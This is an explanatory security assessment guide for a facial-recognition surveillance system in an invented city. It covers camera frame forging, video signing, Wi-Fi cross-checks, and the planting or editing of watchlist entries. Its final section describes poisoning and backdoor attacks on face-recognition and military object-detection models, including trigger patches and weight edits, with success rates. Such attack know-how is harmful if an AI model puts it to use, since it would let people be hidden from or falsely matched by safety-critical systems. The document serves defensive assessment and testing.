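Even a real camera can send false pictures. In *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System*, Nagothu, Schwell and colleagues (2019) used a webcam and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to stand in for a camera that an intruder had already taken over. The software kept a recent recording of the scene with nobody moving in it, and made a new one whenever the light changed or someone moved an object. When it recognised the intruder's face or received a command, it waited for a quiet moment and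 then showed the recording in place of the live view, with matching sound.

Older tricks used a fixed loop, which a guard might notice when the picture stayed sunny after dark. Constantly refreshing the footage removes that clue. The study demonstrates the method with sample frames from a few scenes but does not measure how often a guard would be fooled. The method also needs a still scene to record, which can be found in an alley at three in the morning but seldom on a busy pavement.

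Two of its observations still matter to an assessor. First, investigators can sometimes identify the camera that took a picture from its sensor's noise pattern, but that check doesn't expose the false pictures here because the right camera took them. Second, if the system adds a watermark after the substitution, the watermark marks the false frames as genuine.

Forging video has become easier since 2019. *Media Signing Add-on*, from the camera industry body ONVIF, which writes common specifications for equipment from different makers, warns that everyday apps can now produce manipulated video and that viewers may be unable to detect some changes, such as one person's face being replaced with another's. It proposes that the camera digitally sign the video.

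### How a camera signs its video

A signature lets the server check where video came from without analyzing how it looks. ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026) sets out most of the process. It is easiest to follow for a single camera, such as number 417 in the invented city.

Camera 417 signs with a private key, a secret number held in secure hardware. Axis, a camera maker with its own signing scheme, gives every camera a different private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the camera's signatures but not to create them, and a certificate links that public key to the device.

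Next, the camera computes a hash of each frame, a short number that changes if anyone alters any part of the frame. Compressed video comes in groups, each made of one complete picture followed by frames that depend on it. If I is the complete picture, F a later frame in the same group and H the hash function, the camera records for that frame:

entry for F = H( H(I), H(F) )

Since every entry includes the hash of its group's complete picture, nobody can move a frame into another group without changing its entry. The camera also records the hash of the previous group's complete picture. If an intruder cuts ten seconds out of the video, the hash recorded after the gap no longer matches the complete picture of the group before it.

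Correct hashes do not show that the video is live. An intruder could record camera 417's signed video on Monday and play it to the server on Tuesday with every hash intact. The signed data therefore needs to include the time from a clock the intruder can't set. *Signing Right Away* (2025), a design for signing inside the camera, takes the time and location from trusted hardware instead of the camera's ordinary operating system. Alternatively, the server can send a new random number for the camera to include in the next data it signs, which an earlier recording would not contain.

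The camera then collects the entries and other details into a document, hashes the document and signs the hash with its private key. It inserts the document and signature into the video as extra data, which ordinary players ignore.

Finally, the server checks the certificate against a root certificate, which the operator must obtain separately from a trusted source because an intruder could send a false one along with false video. The server then checks the signature with the public key, recomputes the hashes from the frames it received and compares them. It must also confirm that the key belongs to camera 417, because anyone can buy another camera of the same model, and its signatures will also be genuine.

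In *Signing Right Away*, the signed package can include an attestation, which is proof that specific, certified software did the signing inside a protected part of the processor. Without it, the server can verify which camera sent the video but not what software was running on it.

Little of this is standard equipment yet. ONVIF's scheme is still a release candidate, with the final version due at the end of 2026, so for now buyers have to rely on makers' own schemes. According to Biometric Update, experts think attestation of camera software is technically possible but unlikely to become compulsory soon, partly because so many consumer cameras are unprotected. A police force can require it in its next contract without waiting for a law.

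### What a valid signature leaves open

ONVIF acknowledges that anyone can turn signed video into unsigned video by removing the signature data, so the protection depends on what the server does with unsigned video. Suppose 1,500 of the city's cameras sign their video and the other 500 are too old to do so. If the server accepts both kinds, an intruder can remove the signatures from any feed and change what he likes. The server needs a list of which cameras must sign, and must refuse unsigned video from those.

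ONVIF's workflow is mainly for evidence. The system records the video, and a player later checks whether it is valid. Live face recognition needs that check before the software compares the face with the watchlist. Otherwise, a patrol may stop someone because of a forgery that an investigator discovers much later.

A signature also doesn't verify the scene itself. If a man wears a good mask of someone else's face, camera 417 will sign an accurate picture of the mask. An intruder who controls the camera's software, as in the demonstration by Nagothu and colleagues, may be able to insert false frames before the signing starts, and the camera will sign those too.

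Suppliers' descriptions can blur where the protection starts. On its page for buyers, ONVIF promises proof that video is unaltered since it left the camera's sensor, but its specification guarantees only that nobody has manipulated the video since the device transmitted it. Axis, more carefully, refers to tampering after the video left the camera. *Signing Right Away* aims to also protect the path from the sensor to the place where signing happens. An assessor should ask the supplier exactly where the protection starts.

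The best evidence that keys and certificates bring their own problems comes from photography. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) examines C2PA, a scheme for signing pictures and other media that Adobe, Google, Microsoft and others support. It describes how Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional.

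The team also changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without invalidating the signature, because the phone leaves the location outside the signed part. This would be as dangerous for a drone as a forged picture, since a true image of a house with false coordinates can direct a strike to the wrong house. They also replaced trusted timestamps without being detected. The check can also wrongly reject an unaltered image. An image from an Arizona government trial passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

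These faults are in C2PA, and ONVIF's scheme may not share them. They are directly relevant to *Signing Right Away*, which uses C2PA as its output format. In every case, Golaszewski and colleagues found that the cryptography was sound but the rules around it were weak, so an assessor of any signing scheme should examine its rules first.

### Checking against a second sensor

If an intruder controls the camera, evidence that the video is false has to come from somewhere else. Nagothu and colleagues suggested using the electricity supply. The frequency of mains power constantly drifts slightly and leaves traces in recordings, so a server could compare the traces in the video with the grid's frequency at that moment. An old recording would not match. Their paper gives only the basic idea, and an intruder who knew of the check might try to add matching traces to the forged video.

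In *Forgery Attack Detection in Surveillance Video Streams Using Wi-Fi Channel State Information* (2022), Huang, Li and colleagues used Wi-Fi signals instead. Human bodies reflect these signals, so people moving about a room change the signal between a transmitter and a receiver. The team put two Wi-Fi devices about six metres apart near a camera and trained a neural network to estimate people's poses from the Wi-Fi signal alone. The training targets were poses that other software had found in the video. A second network then compared the Wi-Fi estimates with the poses in the video. If the video shows an empty room while the Wi-Fi signal indicates someone walking across it, the system raises an alarm.

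The researchers recorded for about half an hour in each of two offices and a corridor, with zero to four people present. To make forgeries, they swapped short clips for others or erased people from the picture. The system classified 98.7% of clips correctly. It caught 99.2% of the forged clips and raised a false alarm on 1.8% of the genuine ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested an earlier version frame by frame in *Towards Cross-Modal Forgery Detection and Localization on Live Surveillance Videos*, and it had a false alarm rate of 4.7%.

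A false alarm rate of 1.8% sounds low until one counts the clips. Each lasted 1.6 seconds, so a camera produces 54,000 of them a day:

54,000 × 0.018 ≈ 970 false alarms per camera per day

For 2,000 cameras, that is about 1.9 million false alarms a day. The control room could wait for three suspicious clips in a row, which would take about five seconds. If the errors were independent, that would reduce the total to about 630 a day (0.018³ × 54,000 × 2,000). They probably aren't, because whatever confuses the system in one clip, such as an awkward pose, is likely to be there in the next.

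Another reason for caution is that Huang and colleagues trained and tested the system in the same rooms, so its performance in a new place is unknown, and a crowded street is very different from an office with four people in it. They also assumed that the Wi-Fi data was authentic. Most importantly for face recognition, the radio signal shows where a body is and roughly how it is standing, but not whose face it has. The system would therefore not detect an intruder who changed only a passer-by's face in the video.

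Signatures and Wi-Fi checks therefore have different gaps. The table follows from how the two methods work, provided that the server checks the time of each signature and rejects unsigned video.

| Forgery | Signature check | Wi-Fi check |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder on the network plays an old recording | Catches it | Catches it if people's positions differ |
| Intruder on the network changes a face | Catches it | Misses it |
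| Compromised camera hides a person | Misses it if the change comes before signing | Catches it |
| Compromised camera changes a face | Misses it if the change comes before signing | Misses it |
| Someone wears a mask | Misses it | Misses it |

Another camera can cover the fourth row. If two cameras with overlapping views show the same coat and the same walk but different faces, one of them is wrong. The comparison is useful only if an intruder can't take over both cameras in the same way, so they should differ in software, password and network. A force can't afford that at all 2,000 sites, but it could at the 20 that overlook something sensitive. For a drone, the second view can come from another aircraft or a different kind of sensor, over a separate link.

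### What to ask for, and what a failure looks like

The assessor should first ask for the full laboratory report, because the draft ISO/IEC rules let the developer keep it private and a certificate won't show what the laboratory left out. The report should state whether the tests covered presentation attacks, injection attacks or both, and which successful attacks were left out of the results because they scored too high. It should also give the share of genuine video that the system rejected, since staff will switch off a check that keeps interrupting them.

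A report on a product can't show how the force has installed it, so the force should also authorise a test on its own network. A volunteer agrees to have her photograph on a test watchlist and stays at home. The tester then offers the server several kinds of video in place of the real feed from camera 417:

- yesterday's signed video from the same camera, in which the volunteer walks past
- the same video without its signatures
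- new video of her, correctly signed by another camera of the same model
- signed video with her face edited into a few frames
- video signed with a key that the force has reported as stolen

The server should refuse all five before any face reaches the matching software, alert someone, and record the reason. For the stolen key, the assessor should also note how long the server took to start refusing it, because a thief could use the key until then.

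A separate trial should use a spare camera running altered software. Signatures alone may not detect the alteration, so the trial shows whether attestation or a second sensor does. If the system has neither, the supplier should say so in writing.

If the server rejects all 300 forged clips in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of clips like those. This result doesn't apply to kinds of forged clips that the tester didn't try, which an intruder will look for.

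The most obvious failure is an alert that the volunteer has just passed camera 417 while she is sitting in her kitchen. Other failures are easier to miss. The server may detect the forgery and log a small warning, but still send the alert to a patrol. Or it may lose the signature, treat that as a technical fault and continue with unsigned video to keep the picture on. An intruder can then disable the protection by making the signature fail, even if the supplier describes this behaviour as resilience.

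## Controlling who can add a face or a target to the list

A server that rejects every forged video will still search for everyone on its watchlist, including a journalist whose face an intruder has added.

A false entry like the journalist's is harder to correct than a mistaken match, because proving her identity only confirms that she is the person on the list. In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a watchlist picture of his brother. Officers near London Bridge questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the press summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Someone in Thompson's position can resolve the error by proving who he is.

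### One more face among 10,000

At the pessimistic false match rate of one in a million, the invented city already gets about 500 false alerts a day from its 10,000 listed faces and 50,000 passers-by. The journalist's entry adds very little:

extra false alerts = 50,000 × 0.000001 = 0.05 a day

That is one every 20 days. Suppose she walks past a camera on her way to work and again on her way home, and the system recognises her nine times in ten:

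chance of finding her within a day = 1 − 0.1² = 99%

This calculation assumes the two passes are independent, which they may not be if she wears a scarf all winter. Under that assumption, even a system that recognised her only half the time would have a 99.9% chance of finding her within a five-day working week.

Her alerts, nearly two a day, would not stand out either. A daily total of about 500 varies by about 22 in either direction by chance, so someone watching only the totals would need more than a year and a half to be reasonably sure that they had risen. In a better system, with perhaps one false alert a week, two more alerts a day would be obvious, but staff would log them as correct matches.

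A ceiling on false alerts doesn't help, because one added face changes the rate by only one in a million. In its early trials, South Wales Police set the ceiling at 1 in 1,000, according to the procedure quoted in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). If that means one false alert per 1,000 faces, the invented city could have 50 false alerts a day without exceeding it.

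Under the same procedure, each watchlist entry included a photograph, information about the person, and a response for officers to follow if the system found them. An intruder could change the response for a missing man from a welfare check to an arrest without altering his photograph.

### Getting a false entry past a reviewer

Having somebody look at each picture before it goes on the list is a safeguard that can fail. *Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen with a different kind of list, a database of illegal images. Under several proposals, software on people's phones would turn each photo into a short numerical fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprints of known illegal images, such as child abuse material, before the phone encrypts the photo. If the fingerprints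 matched, the company would receive the photo and might report the user to the police.

The attacker in the study is a government that wants to watch a place, such as a room where a whistleblower meets people, without installing a camera. It can obtain pictures of the place, get new entries into the database and see the photos that the software reports. This lets it see some of the photos that visitors take there with their phones. The software selects photos by place, not by person, but the government can run face recognition on them afterwards.

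The team worked out a limited set of fingerprints that would match as many views of a place as possible. They then slightly altered unrelated pictures so that each would produce a fingerprint close to one in the set but still look like illegal content to a reviewer. The experiment used ordinary pictures from a research collection in place of illegal ones.

They added 1,000 fingerprints to a database of 500,000, an increase of 0.2%. The system then reported an average of 36% of the photos taken in six places with one type of fingerprint, and 24% with another. In one room, it reported 77% of photos with the first type. The share of unrelated photos that it wrongly reported rose only from 0.41% to 0.47% with the first type and from 0.22% to 0.27% with the second. Like the city counting its alerts, a company that watched its totals would see hardly any change.

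The attack usually caught fewer photos when someone had moved the furniture or changed the lighting, and none when a person filled more than about a third of the picture. It also works only if a government can read whatever the software reports.

The defences have limits too. Stricter matching would greatly weaken the attack, but the share of moderately edited illegal images the system catches would fall from 40% to about 2% with the first type of fingerprint, and from 30% to 15% with the second. Hooda and colleagues also suggest a detector for submissions that don't resemble genuine illegal material, and fingerprint models that resist such alterations, though these models would work for only one of the two types. An outside auditor would help, but even one with full access would have to tell true images from imperceptibly altered ones, which nobody can yet do reliably. Some designs accept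 only entries that organisations in two countries both hold, but the attacker can get around this by submitting the same picture to both.

Hooda and colleagues did not test face watchlists, but a face model also turns a picture into numbers that no reviewer can read. A reviewer who approves a photograph therefore has not checked what the system will search for. One easy precaution is to confirm that the system matches the new entry to a second photograph of the same person from the original police record.

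### The "who question"

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, went to court over the South Wales trials, in which police may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Their watchlists held 400 to 800 people, including people with outstanding warrants, suspects, missing people, and people who were "simply of possible interest" for intelligence purposes.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to list, which it called the "who question", and where to use the cameras. One of the force's documents allowed officers to list people "where intelligence is required", which the judges said could cover anyone of interest to the police. Another document left that category out.

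The case was about privacy, but the judges' objection matters just as much for security. An auditor who finds the journalist listed as wanted on a warrant can ask the court for the warrant and learn that there isn't one. But if the entry lists her as of interest for intelligence, no record could prove it false, so a sensible intruder will choose that category.

National guidance is now tighter. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022) allows forces to list people wanted by the courts, suspects, people whose presence would breach bail or a court order, missing people at increased risk, and people who present a risk of harm. Forces may add victims, witnesses and close associates of certain listed people only by exception, with written reasons based on specific intelligence. They should record the source of each image, review every image before each deployment and load the list no more than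 24 hours beforehand.

An intruder could still exploit two gaps. The first is that "risk of harm" rests on intelligence and can include financial harm or a threat to national security, so it is much harder to check than a warrant. The second is that the senior officer who authorises a deployment approves the criteria for the list, but under the guidance is expected to decide on individual entries only in certain cases, such as pictures from outside the police. For an ordinary custody photograph of a suspect, the main check is the review before deployment, which would take 167 hours for the invented city's list at one minute per entry.

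In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge by Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, to the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy. It found that the policy, unlike the one in Bridges, sets detailed criteria for who may go on a watchlist. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned. The legal test was whether the rules constrain officers enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, so a force can pass it even if anyone with a stolen password can edit its watchlist.

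### Longer lists and a new law

Lists have grown much longer since Bridges. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that the Home Office used lists of 1,942 to 6,535 entries in immigration trials at the Welsh port of Holyhead. The Metropolitan Police's list for one day in April 2026 had nearly 18,000 entries. The Home Office is also considering live facial recognition for civil immigration breaches, which would mean listing people who are not suspected of any crime.

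Ben Russell, the national police lead on face recognition, wants a shared national watchlist of the most serious offenders. Each force now builds its own list and typically discards it after use, according to LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*. A single national list might be easier to guard than dozens of local ones, but a false entry could reach every force that loads it, rather than disappearing after one deployment as it normally does now.

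Parliament may soon have to decide how much of this to put into law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026) promised a law requiring police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence, a statutory code of practice, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The announcement doesn't explain how forces should protect their lists from tampering.

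William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked for more detail on audits and inspections. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* also reports that he asked what the law itself will contain and what the government will leave to the code. Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice offer little legal accountability if a force breaches them. The rights group Liberty had asked for more in its response to the government's consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, including independent authorisation and a limited set of purposes written into legislation.

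Computer Weekly reported another proposal, from a coalition of campaign groups, that would make police justify why each person on the list is likely to be where the cameras are. This would improve security the most, because an intruder would have to invent a reason that fits a particular street on a particular day. The rule suits a van parked outside a station for an afternoon, but it would be weak in a city with 2,000 fixed cameras, where living in the city would be reason enough to list almost anyone.

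### What each control costs

A recorded reason is most useful when it points to something outside the watchlist software. If an entry gives a warrant number, the software can look it up in the court's records, so an intruder who adds an entry also has to forge a warrant. This check takes little work once the two systems are connected. Entries based on intelligence need a person to read the file. If the invented city has 2,000 of these and each takes ten minutes, one employee would need about two months to review them.

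The source of the picture needs checking too. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found in a recent review that police forces need to do more to make sure they are allowed to use the images in their reference databases, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

If one person has to propose an entry and another has to approve it, a control-room employee who wants to find a former partner needs an accomplice or a second login. The force then has to keep an approver on duty all night and accept some delay. For urgent cases, such as a missing child, the city could let one officer add an entry that disappears after two hours unless a second officer approves it. Deleting an entry or changing what the system does after a match should also need a second person. These checks protect less if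 both people rely on the same file or use the same login system.

An intruder who can write directly to the database can bypass on-screen approval. The proposer and the approver can each sign the entry with a private key, as camera 417 signs its video, and the matching server can reject any entry without both signatures. The signatures must cover the photograph, the reason, the response and the expiry date. The server should also compute the embedding from the signed photograph, because an intruder could otherwise keep the photograph and replace the embedding.

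Signing each entry doesn't reveal when one has been deleted, so someone also has to sign the whole list, with its date and number of entries. The main difficulty is managing the keys, since officers lose their cards or leave the force. A supplier that has never built signing into its system will probably charge to add it. If an officer signs a false reason for an entry, the server will still accept it.

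Expiry dates limit how long a false entry lasts. With a 30-day limit, the city's staff would have to renew about 330 entries a day, which is 11 hours of work at two minutes each, and they would sometimes drop a wanted person by mistake. Rebuilding the whole list from police records every night takes less work. It removes any face that an intruder added only to the matching server, but not one planted in the police records themselves. It also comes too late to protect the journalist, whom the system has a 99% chance of finding on the first day.

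Deleting old lists protects the people on them but can prevent an investigator from finding out who was on the list on a given day. From October 2018, South Wales Police could reconstruct a past list from the record numbers of the people whose records it had extracted for that day. This reconstruction would leave out any face that an intruder had added after the extraction. If the server also kept a signed hash of each list it loaded, the force could tell that the loaded list differed from the reconstructed one without storing the faces.

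Audits can miss a single false entry. An outside auditor who checks 300 of the city's 10,000 entries has a 3% chance of picking the journalist's. If 1% of the list were false, the same sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. Sampling can detect carelessness that produces many false entries, but to find one planted face, the auditor has to compare the whole list with the records behind it, which software can do, and then read the file for every entry without a matching record.

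The ICO's published audits cover data protection more generally. In August 2026 it reported on five forces and made 107 recommendations, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. The article also mentions three operations in Suffolk with four arrests, two of them during a deployment that produced no alerts. The Holyhead records show a similar mismatch, with two positive alerts but four positive interventions. Officers may have recognised somebody themselves, but an auditor should still be able to trace every stop either to an alert and a list entry or to another recorded reason.

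The journalist is the person most likely to know that her entry is false, but normally nobody tells her it exists. Police can't warn a wanted man that he is on the list, and the Court of Appeal said that any new policy would have to respect the principle of "neither confirm nor deny". But when officers stop someone after an alert, they can tell her the recorded reason and give her a reference number that an outside body can use to check the entry. A force could also write to witnesses and victims once their entries expire, though some of those letters would reveal an investigation, so someone would have to decide case by case. Notice at a stop also fails if the intruder only wants to know where the journalist is and makes sure that no officer approaches her.

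### How armies choose their targets

Armies publish some of their procedures for choosing targets but generally keep the lists secret. Under *Joint Targeting*, the US military's published doctrine, a headquarters or unit first nominates a target. Vetting then assesses whether the supporting intelligence is accurate. Validation checks whether the target fits the commander's objectives and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

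The doctrine also provides for a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, and a restricted list of targets that need special care or approval. Removing a hospital from the no-strike list can be as deadly as adding a house to the target list, so all three lists need the same protection.

The US has had separate rules for strikes on terrorism suspects away from active battlefields. Under the Obama administration's 2013 rules, released with redactions in 2016, lawyers and senior officials from several agencies reviewed the nomination of a named person. Later administrations replaced those rules.

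On paper, these procedures demand more than British guidance does for an ordinary police entry, because they separate the check on the evidence from the check on legality. But outsiders can verify much less. Bridges could take a police force to court, where judges read its documents and found a category too vague. A person on a target list seldom has that chance before the strike. The doctrine describes the steps, but it cannot show how many nominations reviewers reject or how many people can edit an entry after approval. An assessor inside government should ask for both numbers.

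Edits to a target's entry matter because targets move and their coordinates have to be updated. Changing the third decimal place of a latitude by one moves the point about 110 metres, which is enough to hit a different building. New coordinates should therefore cancel the earlier approval and send the entry back for vetting. The Financial Times described an Israeli rule under which two senior officers independently confirm that a target is in place. That check does not protect against a forged report that put a man on the list, because both officers can be right that he is in the house.

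Software can now help produce the nominations. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a contractor, Primer Technologies, that advertised a platform for automatically generating targeting reports from open-source intelligence. They call this kind of intelligence notorious for inaccuracies and misinformation. An enemy who can't reach the target list could publish false material for such software to collect. Whoever vets the report should trace each claim to where it first appeared and count posts copied from one another as one source.

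### Trying to plant a false entry

An assessor can test the controls by trying to list a volunteer, with written permission from her and from the force. The tester should try each way in:

- the ordinary screen, with one person acting as both proposer and approver
- the matching server's database
- the supplier's maintenance access
- the police records from which the force builds the list

The tester should then try to delete a test entry and change the response set for another. For each attempt, the assessor notes whether the server blocked it, who received a warning and how long the warning took. If the volunteer can walk past a camera and set off an alert, at least one control has failed.

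The police records deserve the most attention. If the tester can plant a false suspect there, officers may approve and sign the entry in good faith, and every later check will pass. To test the approvers, the tester can mix a plausible request whose case file is missing into the routine ones. An approver who accepts it is probably not opening the files.

The assessor should also ask the force to show who was on the list at noon last Tuesday, which entries have disappeared since, and who proposed and approved the ten newest entries. If staff need a week to answer, they would need at least as long to find the journalist.

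## Checking the recognition model for tampering

The recognition model determines which faces match the watchlist, so someone who alters the model can make it miss a particular person on the list, or confuse them with somebody else, without touching the cameras or the list. The system can then fail to identify that person even if the watchlist is complete and correctly signed.

### How somebody alters a model

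A face recognition model is a file of millions of numbers, called weights, which the software adjusts during training. An engineer can't tell from reading the weights what the model does with a given face.

An attacker who can add or relabel training pictures, which researchers call poisoning, can teach the model a false rule, for instance that everyone wearing a certain pair of glasses is the same person. Le Roux and colleagues found in experiments that a backdoor of this kind still worked when they had altered only one training picture in 2,000. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of poisoned sensor data, treats every unsigned stage between the sensor and the training run as a possible way in.

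A company with clean data can still produce an altered model if someone has tampered with its tools. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes a malicious add-on to training software that could, among other things, manipulate a model's results for one subgroup. A supplier can also deliver a model with a backdoor already in it, and anyone who can write to the finished model file can edit the weights directly.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary monitoring has a good chance of catching sabotage because performance drops, but a subverted model can keep performing well for years.

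### Hiding one man

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir gave an early demonstration of such tampering in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023). They edited only the last-layer weights of FaceNet, a well-known face model, without retraining it. To hide a person, they needed only some pictures of him. The edit flattened the part of the embedding space where his pictures clustered, so the model no longer matched two pictures of him.

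Researchers edited a face recognition model so that it would fail to recognize a chosen celebrity, and repeated the test separately for ten celebrities. The edited model failed to match two pictures of the same celebrity 97% to 98% of the time. Its accuracy on other people was 99.35% before the edits and between 99.25% and 99.38% after them. When the researchers made all ten edits to the same model, accuracy was still 98.87%. A different edit caused the model to match pictures of Morgan Freeman with pictures of Scarlett Johansson 98% of the time.

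Tampering that makes the model match two different people is mainly a danger where no human checks the result, such as at an automatic gate. A control-room operator who sees Freeman's face beside Johansson's will reject the alert. Tampering that hides a person from the model is worse for a police force, because there is no alert for anyone to review.

In *Manipulating Weights in Face-Recognition AI Systems*, the security writer Schneier (2023) called editing a model's weights a weird attack because the attacker needs access to the system's internals. But Zehavi and colleagues described a way to do it without a break-in. An attacker downloads a public model, edits it and uploads it again as an improved version, which a company then uses to build its product. A supplier's own staff also already have access to the model's internals.

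The edit leaves a mathematical trace in the last layer that an expert can look for, but the team found a way to hide it. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the model has not been tampered with.

### What an accuracy test can't detect

Suppose the invented city tests a new model with a fresh photograph of each of the 10,000 people on its watchlist, and the model misses 100 of them. If somebody had tampered with the model to make it miss one more man, it would miss 101. The number of misses would vary by about ten between sets of photographs anyway, so nobody would notice the extra one.

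*Poisoned Acoustics* gives the general rule:

largest possible fall in overall accuracy = the targeted group's share of the data

For one man in 10,000, that is a hundredth of a percentage point.

A backdoor with a trigger may lower the score even less. If the trigger is a particular pair of glasses, a test with a million pictures won't activate it unless those glasses appear in one of them. *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025) found that an altered model for choosing landing zones for air taxis and similar craft did well in normal tests but picked the wrong zones when the trigger appeared.

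Test images from the same source as the training images can make a bad model look excellent. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes a model trained on radar images of tanks and other military vehicles that had been deliberately poisoned so that the background revealed the correct label. The model scored 99.86% on test images with the same flaw and 82.18% on clean ones. A supplier who provides both the model and the test set may therefore report a misleadingly high score in good faith, so the city needs test images that it has collected itself.

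A check for tampering also needs to test the whole pipeline. One of the backdoored face models that Le Roux and colleagues built had normal accuracy on its own, but it matched every face with every other once they installed it behind the other software. They suspect that the grey padding added during alignment triggered the backdoor.

An altered model can pass an accuracy test as easily as an unaltered one, so passing is no evidence that the model hasn't been tampered with. A model should still have to pass the test before anyone uses it.

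### One altered model in a working pipeline

Le Roux and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in one model would survive the rest of the pipeline. They combined two face detectors, two live-face checks and five face models into 20 system configurations, and tried 15 attack cases on them. No system had a backdoor in more than one of its three models.

Most of the attacks have two stages. An accomplice enrols in the system while wearing the trigger, such as a small patch on the face. Later, someone else wearing the same trigger stands before the camera, and the attack succeeds if the system takes the two for the same person. The team measured success with a simple formula:

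survival rate = detection rate × live-face pass rate × false match rate

The false match rate here covers only pairs of different people who are both wearing the trigger. With a backdoor in the face model and a small patch as the trigger, the averages were:

0.992 × 0.203 × 0.976 ≈ 0.197, or about 20%

The detector found nearly every patched face, and the face model matched nearly every pair that reached it. The live-face check stopped most attacks by rejecting four out of five people with a patch on their face, even though they were real people who were physically present. In a system without this check, the attacks' survival rate depends only on the other two stages and rises to about 97%.

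An attacker doesn't have to alter the face model. The table gives the highest average success against the whole system for each altered model.

| Altered model | Patch, mask or glasses | Pattern over the whole face |
|---|---|---|
| Face detector | 19.4% | 74.8% |
| Live-face check | 36.5% | 61.0% |
| Face model | 21.7% | 64.1% |

The result for the detector is surprising, since a detector only finds faces and doesn't compare them. In one version of the attack, the backdoor made the detector draw its box around the trigger instead of the face. The unaltered face model then compared one trigger patch with another and found them alike, which was in a sense correct. In another version, the backdoor misplaced the eyes, nose and mouth, so that alignment distorted the face into a shape that was absent from the later models' training data. An assessor who examines only the face model would miss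 both versions.

The choice of live-face check made a big difference, but neither check was better in both cases. With the detector altered in one way, the attack succeeded 90.6% of the time with the first check and 1.4% with the second, with everything else the same. With the detector altered in a different way, it succeeded 70.1% of the time with the first check and 83.2% with the second.

These figures should be discounted for two reasons. The results in the right-hand column depend on a faint pattern spread over the entire face, which the team says is hardly possible to produce in real life. The systems also accepted matches too easily. On ordinary pictures, the unaltered face models matched different people about 5% of the time, compared with the worst case of one in a million assumed for the invented city. A stricter threshold would probably reject some of the triggered matches too.

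The team tried a physical version with a beige sticky note as the trigger. They photographed ten volunteers nine times over two days. Up to 70% of the pairs matched when both pictures came from the same day, but only about 20% matched when they came from different days, probably because the lighting had changed. Both figures are rough because there were little more than 50 pairs. Even at 20%, an attacker who could come back for five independent attempts would have a 67% chance of getting through at least once.

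The need for an accomplice is a more serious obstacle. Le Roux and colleagues also tried to build a backdoor that would match anyone wearing the trigger to people who had enrolled normally, but it succeeded less than 10% of the time against whole systems. An accomplice can enrol himself at a staff entrance or a border gate. On a police watchlist, however, the reference picture is usually a custody photograph taken by officers, who are unlikely to let a suspect wear a sticky note on his forehead. A criminal also gains little from resembling someone the police are looking for. He would rather match no one, and the study did not cover attempts to evade detection. An attack that hides a man, as in 2023, is a more immediate danger for the city's 2,000 cameras.

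Inspecting the model would not have stopped every attack in the study. In one, nobody had altered any of the models, and the accomplice and the attacker wore a pattern computed to confuse the face model. This attack succeeded 24.3% of the time, slightly more often than attacks that used a patch or mask with a backdoored model.

### Tanks, drones and radar

Targeting software depends on object detectors, which find things in a picture and label them. *ODPure* (2026) says that a backdoored detector can mislabel an object, miss it, or report one that isn't there. On a battlefield, that could mean a tank labelled as a civilian lorry, a tank that goes undetected, or a nonexistent tank reported in a school courtyard.

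The most direct military test had a reassuring result. For *AutoDetect* (2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small coloured patch to some of the training pictures and relabelled the vehicles in them as trucks, so that the detector would classify anything as a truck when the patch was in view. With 20% of the pictures poisoned, the attack worked at most 10% of the time. Its highest success rate, 52%, required poisoning 40% of the pictures. By then the detector's score on clean pictures had fallen from 94% to about 72%, and it was also classifying many vehicles as trucks when there was no patch. These errors would have led any army that tested the detector to reject it.

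That result should not be relied on. Liezenga and colleagues stress that their collection was small and that they had no large military dataset. Le Roux and colleagues adapted the same attack for face detectors, poisoned at most 10% of a much larger collection, and got success rates of up to 99% on the detector alone.

Later work is also moving from digital patches to real objects. *BadDet+* (2026) reviews experiments in which a particular T-shirt made a detector miss the person wearing it and a basketball served as a trigger. It notes that triggers created on a computer tend to fail in the physical world, and that one team got better results by training with photographs of real triggers. *DETOUR* (2026) presents an attack designed to be practical, and evaluates competing attacks partly by whether their triggers work from several viewpoints and anywhere in the image.

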